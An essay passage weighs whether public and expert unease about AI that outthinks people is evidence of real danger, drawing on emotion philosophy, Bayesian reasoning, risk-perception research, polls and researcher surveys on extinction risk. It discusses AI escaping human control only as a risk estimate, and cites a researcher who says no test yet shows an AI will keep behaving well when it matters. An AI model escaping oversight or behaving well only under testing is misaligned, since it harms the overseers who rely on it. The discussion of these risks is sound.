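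## Whether the unease is a guide to the danger

Carlsmith's method gives very different answers depending on a few guesses, so other evidence about the danger would be welcome. The unease itself might be evidence, since people are sometimes right to trust a bad feeling before they can explain it. Most people have never read an argument about off switches or instrumental goals, yet many feel that something is wrong with building machines cleverer than themselves. An experienced nurse who thinks a patient looks wrong should probably call the doctor, even if every reading on the monitor is normal. She has seen thousands of patients and found out which of them got worse, but nobody has had that kind of practice with machines that outthink people.

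### When fear fits its object

Many philosophers of emotion hold that fear presents its object as dangerous. When someone is afraid of a dog, her heart may race, but the dog also seems to her to be a threat. Her fear is therefore fitting if the dog is dangerous and unfitting if it is harmless. Her fear can also be out of proportion to the danger, as when she is terrified of a dog that might at worst nip her ankle.

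A fear can be reasonable without being fitting. A bank clerk who faces a robber with a realistic toy gun has good reason to fear the gun, though it can't hurt him. A child playing with an unexploded shell feels no fear, though fear would be fitting.

In "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against confusing whether a feeling fits its object with whether it is useful or decent to feel. A cruel joke may be funny even if it would be wrong to laugh. A climber on a narrow ledge might be safer without fear, since fear makes her hands shake, but her fear still fits because the drop is dangerous.

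People on both sides of the argument about AI judge the danger by the effects of fear. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports the complaint that talk of doomsday distracts from more immediate harms and may lead to rules that favour the largest companies. Others reply that people who aren't afraid won't prepare. Both may be right about what fear does, but that doesn't show whether the machines are dangerous.

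Fear can also persist after people change their minds about the danger. D'Arms and Jacobson call such feelings recalcitrant emotions. A passenger may know that flying is safer than driving and still grip the armrest during take-off. If unease about thinking machines is like this, arguments will often fail to remove it, as Turing suspected, but that won't show the arguments are bad.

Psychiatrists have to apply these distinctions to patients. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026) divides anxiety about AI into five kinds: fear of falling behind, of losing one's job or role, of opaque systems that watch and judge people, of a blurred boundary between people and machines, and of catastrophe. Jo considers the anxiety a source of stress that can make existing problems worse, not a diagnosis. A clinician should find out whether the patient's fear rests on realistic risks or has become persistently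 out of proportion to the threat.

A doctor can judge whether a translator's fear for her job is fitting by asking about her employer and her work. It is much harder to judge a patient's fear that humanity will end, because specialists disagree widely about how large that threat is. The doctor can still treat this patient, because lying awake every night does her no good even if her fear is fitting.

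### The wisdom of repugnance

The best-known defence of gut reactions as evidence is "The Wisdom of Repugnance", an essay on cloning that the American bioethicist Leon Kass published in 1997, after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Kass conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them. But he thought that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", which reason cannot fully put into words. Hardly anyone can give an argument against eating human flesh as strong as their horror of it, yet this doesn't make them doubt that it is wrong. Someone could make the same case for trusting the shudder people feel at a computer that is hungry and afraid.

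The philosopher Martha Nussbaum answered in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust has a terrible record. People have felt it towards Jews, women, gay men and members of lower castes, and have used it to justify treating them badly. She blames the nature of disgust, which she thinks expresses a fear of contamination and a wish to forget that we are animals who decay and die. She finds indignation more trustworthy because it concerns harm, and people can check whether harm was done.

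Nussbaum's criticism applies more easily to eeriness than to fear of harm. There is also an experimental reason to worry about relying on eeriness. Gray and Wegner's participants felt uneasy about a man who could not feel, so an unusual but harmless person might provoke the same unease as an unusual machine.

Kass could reply that repugnance at cruelty is often wise, and that he never called repugnance infallible. But then we need a way to tell when it is wise and when it is foolish. If the test is whether somebody gets hurt, then our case rests on the harm, and repugnance only helps us decide where to look for it.

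A debunking argument discounts a belief or feeling because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates this with pills that make people believe things about Napoleon. If you found out that you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo only because someone slipped you such a pill, you would have reason to stop relying on the belief until you had looked it up, even though it is true.

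Some of the unease about machines looks vulnerable to this kind of argument. If a machine is eerie because it seems to have feelings and we expect machines not to, the eeriness has little to do with what it can or will do. The same goes for unease that comes from wounded pride. However, debunking a feeling doesn't show that its object is safe, just as a thermometer stuck at 39 degrees doesn't show that the patient has no fever. Even if robots frighten us only because of films, it doesn't follow that there is nothing to worry about.

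### What a feeling is worth as evidence

A feeling tracks a danger if people tend to have it where the danger is present and not where it is absent. Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much such a feeling is worth. Let D mean that a new thing is dangerous and U that people feel uneasy about it. Then

P(D given U) = P(U given D) × P(D) / [P(U given D) × P(D) + P(U given not D) × P(not D)]

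Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 out of 100 new technologies are dangerous, and that people feel uneasy about 9 of those 10 and about 54 of the 90 harmless ones (60 per cent). They are then uneasy about 63 technologies, of which 9 are dangerous. Knowing that people are uneasy about a technology therefore raises the probability that it is dangerous from 10 per cent to 9/63, or about 14 per cent.

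If people felt uneasy about only 9 of the 90 harmless technologies, 9 of the 18 that made them uneasy would be dangerous, and the probability would rise to 50 per cent.

| Uneasy about dangerous things | Uneasy about harmless things | Probability of danger if people are uneasy | Probability of danger if people are calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

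The strength of unease as evidence depends on how much more often people feel it about dangerous things than about harmless ones. A timid person who never misses a danger is a poor guide if she is also afraid of almost everything else. In the last row, a debunking argument has succeeded completely, so unease is worthless as evidence and the probability stays at 10 per cent instead of falling to zero. Someone who had arrived at 30 per cent by studying the arguments would stay at 30.

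The number of uneasy people makes up for the weakness of each person's feeling as evidence only to the extent that they became uneasy independently. With the figures in the first row, ten people who became uneasy independently would raise the probability from 10 per cent to about 86. But if all ten became uneasy because of the same film, they would count as roughly one person. So a poll of a thousand people may be very good evidence about those people, but it is weaker evidence about AI than a thousand independent reactions would be.

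### What makes a technology dreadful

In "Perception of Risk", published in *Science* in 1987, Paul Slovic described research in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities. Two groups of qualities stood out. Slovic called them "dread risk", which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and involuntary, and "unknown risk", which covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to take effect. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings matched annual deaths much more closely than the public's did. When members of the League of Women Voters ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, they put nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd. Experts put nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh.

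A machine that outthinks people would score high on both kinds of quality, so Slovic's findings predict that people would consider it very risky whether or not it was. That partly debunks their judgement, because novelty alone does no harm and people would eventually get used to a dangerous machine as well as a safe one. But lack of control and the potential for catastrophe are a large part of what makes something dangerous, so people who respond to those qualities are responding to something relevant. Slovic saw wisdom as well as error in public attitudes. Deaths per year would also be a useless measure here, as it is for nuclear war, which has killed nobody since 1945 but shouldn't be ranked as a smaller risk than bicycles.

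People have feared some useful technologies and accepted some dangerous ones without unease. In 1802 the cartoonist James Gillray drew newly vaccinated patients with small cows bursting out of their arms and faces, but vaccination went on to eradicate smallpox. In the twentieth century, shoe shops X-rayed children's feet for decades to check whether new shoes fitted, and builders filled houses with asbestos. Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators because the gases were neither poisonous nor flammable. Refrigerators probably frightened no one, but the gases turned out to damage the ozone layer.

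Such stories can't give us a success rate, because people retell the fears that look silly now. For the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner (2013) reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms about health or the environment. They found only four that clearly were. Most of the rest involved real risks or questions that scientists had not settled. But these alarms had often started with scientists or regulators who had some evidence, rather than with unease alone. Nobody knows what figures belong in the Bayes table for public unease about technology. The cases of asbestos and refrigerators suggest that 90 per cent is much too high for dangers that look ordinary.

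### What the public says it fears

Much of the recent polling comes from the United States. Pauketat and colleagues cite AIMS, a survey of attitudes to AI run by the Sentience Institute, a research group. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey for Yahoo News. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers the speed of progress. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, part of which covers the same subject. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports what people expect AI to do to the country.

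| Survey of US adults | Date | Question in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, in Pauketat and colleagues | 2023 | Is AI a likely cause of human extinction? | 48% agreed |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, 1,770 people, in SmarterArticles | October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The same survey | October 2025 | How likely is AI to become too advanced for humans to control? | 63% somewhat or very likely |
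| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,320 people | 16 June–19 July 2026 | What will AI's impact on the US be over the next 10 years? | 39% negative, 18% positive |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune | Published October 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast |

The startling figures on extinction probably overstate what people believe. People tend to agree with statements in polls, and "somewhat likely" is vague, especially when the question sets no date. Respondents also risk nothing by their answer. In the Yahoo survey, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful, which suggests that many people who expect machines to destroy humanity also find chatbots helpful. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens to pick all the words that described their feelings about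 advances in AI, more chose the milder "cautious" (54 per cent) than "concerned" (47 per cent).

It is also unclear how much of the worry is about being outthought. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The Annenberg researchers asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life. In the summer wave, 69 per cent expected harm to privacy, 61 per cent to children's safety online and 58 per cent to jobs. The researchers didn't ask about loss of control, so we don't know how it would have ranked. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025. It also found that people increasingly see AI as comparable to humans but not better. Most people are therefore not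 reacting to a machine they think already outthinks them, though they may be anticipating one.

Loss of control does worry people when pollsters ask about it directly. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But that poll came out on 18 September, just after several researchers had made headlines by warning of this. Without an earlier poll that used the same question, nobody can tell how much the headlines added to the worry.

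Another way to test whether unease tracks the danger is to compare countries. If superintelligent machines threatened everyone, they would threaten Japan as much as Australia. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that 63 per cent of American adults agreed with Ipsos's statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous." Ipsos has put this statement to people in around 30 countries and repeatedly found English-speaking countries among the most nervous and Japan among the least. A danger that all these countries share can't explain those differences, which might instead reflect something more local, such as how well people expect their government to protect them if they lose their jobs.

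The pattern is similar for age. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,800 Russian adults, conducted from 3 to 6 November 2026, which asked whether fears that AI's development could escape human control are justified or exaggerated. Eighteen per cent said they were definitely justified, and another 41 per cent said they were more or less justified. The combined share rose steadily with age, from 49 per cent of those under 30 to 68 per cent of those over 60. In the United States, young people were more pessimistic than old people. Annenberg found that 47 per cent of Americans under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact, against 30 per cent of those 65 or older. The questions differ, and older Russians and young Americans may have quite different things in mind. But if age made people better or worse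 at sensing the danger, concern should change with age in the same direction in both countries.

Unease can grow alongside enthusiasm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 to 59 per cent in a year, while anxiety also rose.

### Knowledge, events and films

Lack of understanding doesn't seem to fully explain people's fear of AI, because those who use it most are nearly as worried as everyone else. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), half of Americans called themselves worried about AI in August 2026, and so did 48 per cent of those who use it every day. The Annenberg survey found a larger difference when it asked about AI's impact on the country. Only 29 per cent of heavy users, who had also heard much more about AI,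 expected a negative impact, against 54 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month. But attitude may affect familiarity, since people who hate AI have a good reason not to use it. Young adults were also more negative than old people, even though they had heard more about AI.

Jo cites a study in which people who understood AI better were less anxious about it, and recommends education as part of treatment. Education may well help a patient who thinks that her phone is plotting against her. But Jo also defines AI anxiety as distress from not sufficiently understanding or controlling AI's effects and development. This definition makes it easy to treat fear as a symptom of ignorance, even in researchers who know the technology thoroughly and are afraid because nobody, themselves included, understands it well enough.

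Events seem to have changed public opinion less than one might expect. The break-in at Hugging Face and a series of public warnings came between Pew's survey in February and the AP-NORC poll in October, yet the share who thought AI was moving too fast went from 63 to 64 per cent. The polls aren't strictly comparable, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave a definite answer, but there is no sign of a large surge. The Annenberg team interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both spring and summer and found no significant change in their view of AI's impact, though the second round ended too early to show much effect of the break-in. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, so public opinion can move quickly, at least on a local issue.

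Unease about AI was already rising before the incidents. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in March in which 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. In the Rutgers survey, the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. People may have been responding to better machines, to news of lay-offs or to each other's unease. All of these grew at the same time, so the polls can't separate their effects.

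Fiction must have some influence, but it is hard to say how much. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which the robots rise against humanity. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC poll, brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it, apparently to explain other people's fear. His own main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

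Films could also give people a fear that fits the danger, but for bad reasons. Their machines usually hate us or want revenge, and the serious arguments don't depend on either. Someone who stays out of the water because of *Jaws* has a badly distorted idea of sharks, but a shark might still be there. Jo suggests that imagined scenarios, the media and warnings from prominent experts can all strengthen fear of catastrophe. Only the experts' warnings are likely to be much of a guide to the danger, and only if the experts' own fear is a guide to it.

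### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest survey of AI researchers on this question. It carried out the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, summarises that round. The organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues. About 10 per cent answered, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

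The most quoted question was how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When the organisers combined three versions of the question, 26 per cent of researchers put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

People often misquote this figure. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, told TVW that the median view is about a 10 per cent chance "that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". But the researchers also counted outcomes in which people permanently lose power, even if that happens gradually and nobody dies.

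The number is also imprecise. The same survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and researchers thought this as likely as not by 2042. When asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that the wording affected the answers a good deal. People also tend to pick round numbers when they have little evidence, and the rise in the median from 5 to 10 may be partly a step from one round number to the next.

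Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, written about the previous round, argues that the framing of the questions exaggerates the danger. Researchers could have answered zero, but considering the end of humanity for a minute may make it seem more likely. In the discussion below Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader also pointed out that researchers who aren't concerned about AI may not bother to open such a survey. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, defends their method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, her team found that most of the groups they could compare had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about traits such as where people work, but it can't rule out a difference in how worried they were, because nobody knows how worried those who didn't respond are. The sample probably also contains too few people from the leading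 AI companies, which now publish less in the venues used to find researchers' addresses.

Smaller surveys show wide disagreement. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said between 60 and 80 per cent, others thought the evidence very weak, and others said that nobody knows enough to give a number. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but that 10 per cent seemed not unreasonable.

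Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online survey of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. Most saw the greatest risks in how people use AI and in its effects on society. Even so, 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

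*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants give their judgements over several rounds and see how others answered. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more if nothing changes. These estimates are less alarming than they sound, because the study counted a loss of more than 100 billion dollars as catastrophic. A bad cyberattack could cause a loss that large even if no machine could outthink people.

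Experts and the public differ in what they fear about AI as well as in how much they fear it. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* quotes the AI Index's conclusion that they disagree about nearly everything in AI's future, except that both expect it to damage elections and personal relationships. The public may even be more pessimistic than experts about extinction. Most people in the Yahoo survey called it "somewhat likely", and a researcher who puts the chance at 10 per cent would be unlikely to describe it that way.

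*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The 10% figure matches the median among human researchers. However, the models learned from what people have written, very likely including articles about the survey, so their answer should not be treated as an independent estimate.

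### Fear among the people who build it

Employees of AI companies can see unreleased models and internal test results, so their fear might reflect evidence that nobody else has. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand of them published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (full text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They describe "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it, and note that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The tools are for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

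Signing the letter is therefore weak evidence of terror. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed because he thought having the option was obviously good. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed. Another OpenAI employee looked forward to a galaxy with many superintelligences. Others were much more frightened, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Nate Soares criticised the letter for playing down the danger, while Mowshowitz thought its mildness allowed so many people to sign.

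Mowshowitz reported that 1,224 people had signed when he wrote. In an early count, signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, or about 4 per cent of the three together. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate. The other 96 per cent are not necessarily calm, since some may never have seen the letter and others may not want to sign public statements about their employer. Many of the most senior people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

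Selection is a problem here too. Anthropic was founded by people who were worried about AI safety and has attracted others like them. If they were afraid before they joined, their fear can't be a result of what they saw there. Differences in fear between the companies may reflect whom each one hires rather than how dangerous its models are.

Self-interest may also shape what people say about the danger. A company that warns its product may soon be too powerful to control is also advertising that power, and regulation can protect large companies from small ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language, which makes the letter less like a staff revolt and more like company policy. But many employees also have a financial reason to oppose a slowdown. They own shares in companies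 that are worth so much because investors expect fast progress, so a real slowdown could cost them a lot of money. TVW reports Yann LeCun's view that the biggest danger is that a few companies will capture and centralise AI. He spent years running AI research at Meta, which gives its models away, so his view also suited his employer.

Bayes' theorem also helps with motives, by having us ask how much more likely people would be to give a warning if the danger were real than if it were not. If a chief executive would issue the same warning either way, we learn nothing from it. A resignation is more informative, because it usually means giving something up. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. The L.A. Times'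 *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong about the future.

Some people who worry about AI have no stake in the industry. In 2023 many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that their warnings deserve to be taken seriously partly because many of the signatories are independent of the companies. That answers the suspicion that they are selling something, but they are not independent of one another. They have read the same books, gone to the same conferences and heard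 the same number, 10 per cent, for years, so a thousand signatures are stronger evidence than one, but far less than a thousand times stronger.

Experts can offer reasons that others can check, which an uneasy member of the public usually can't. One signer from Google DeepMind wrote that we can test whether an AI behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will go on behaving well when it matters. If that is true, it is worth knowing regardless of who wrote it or how afraid they were, and someone could show that it no longer holds by inventing a reliable test.
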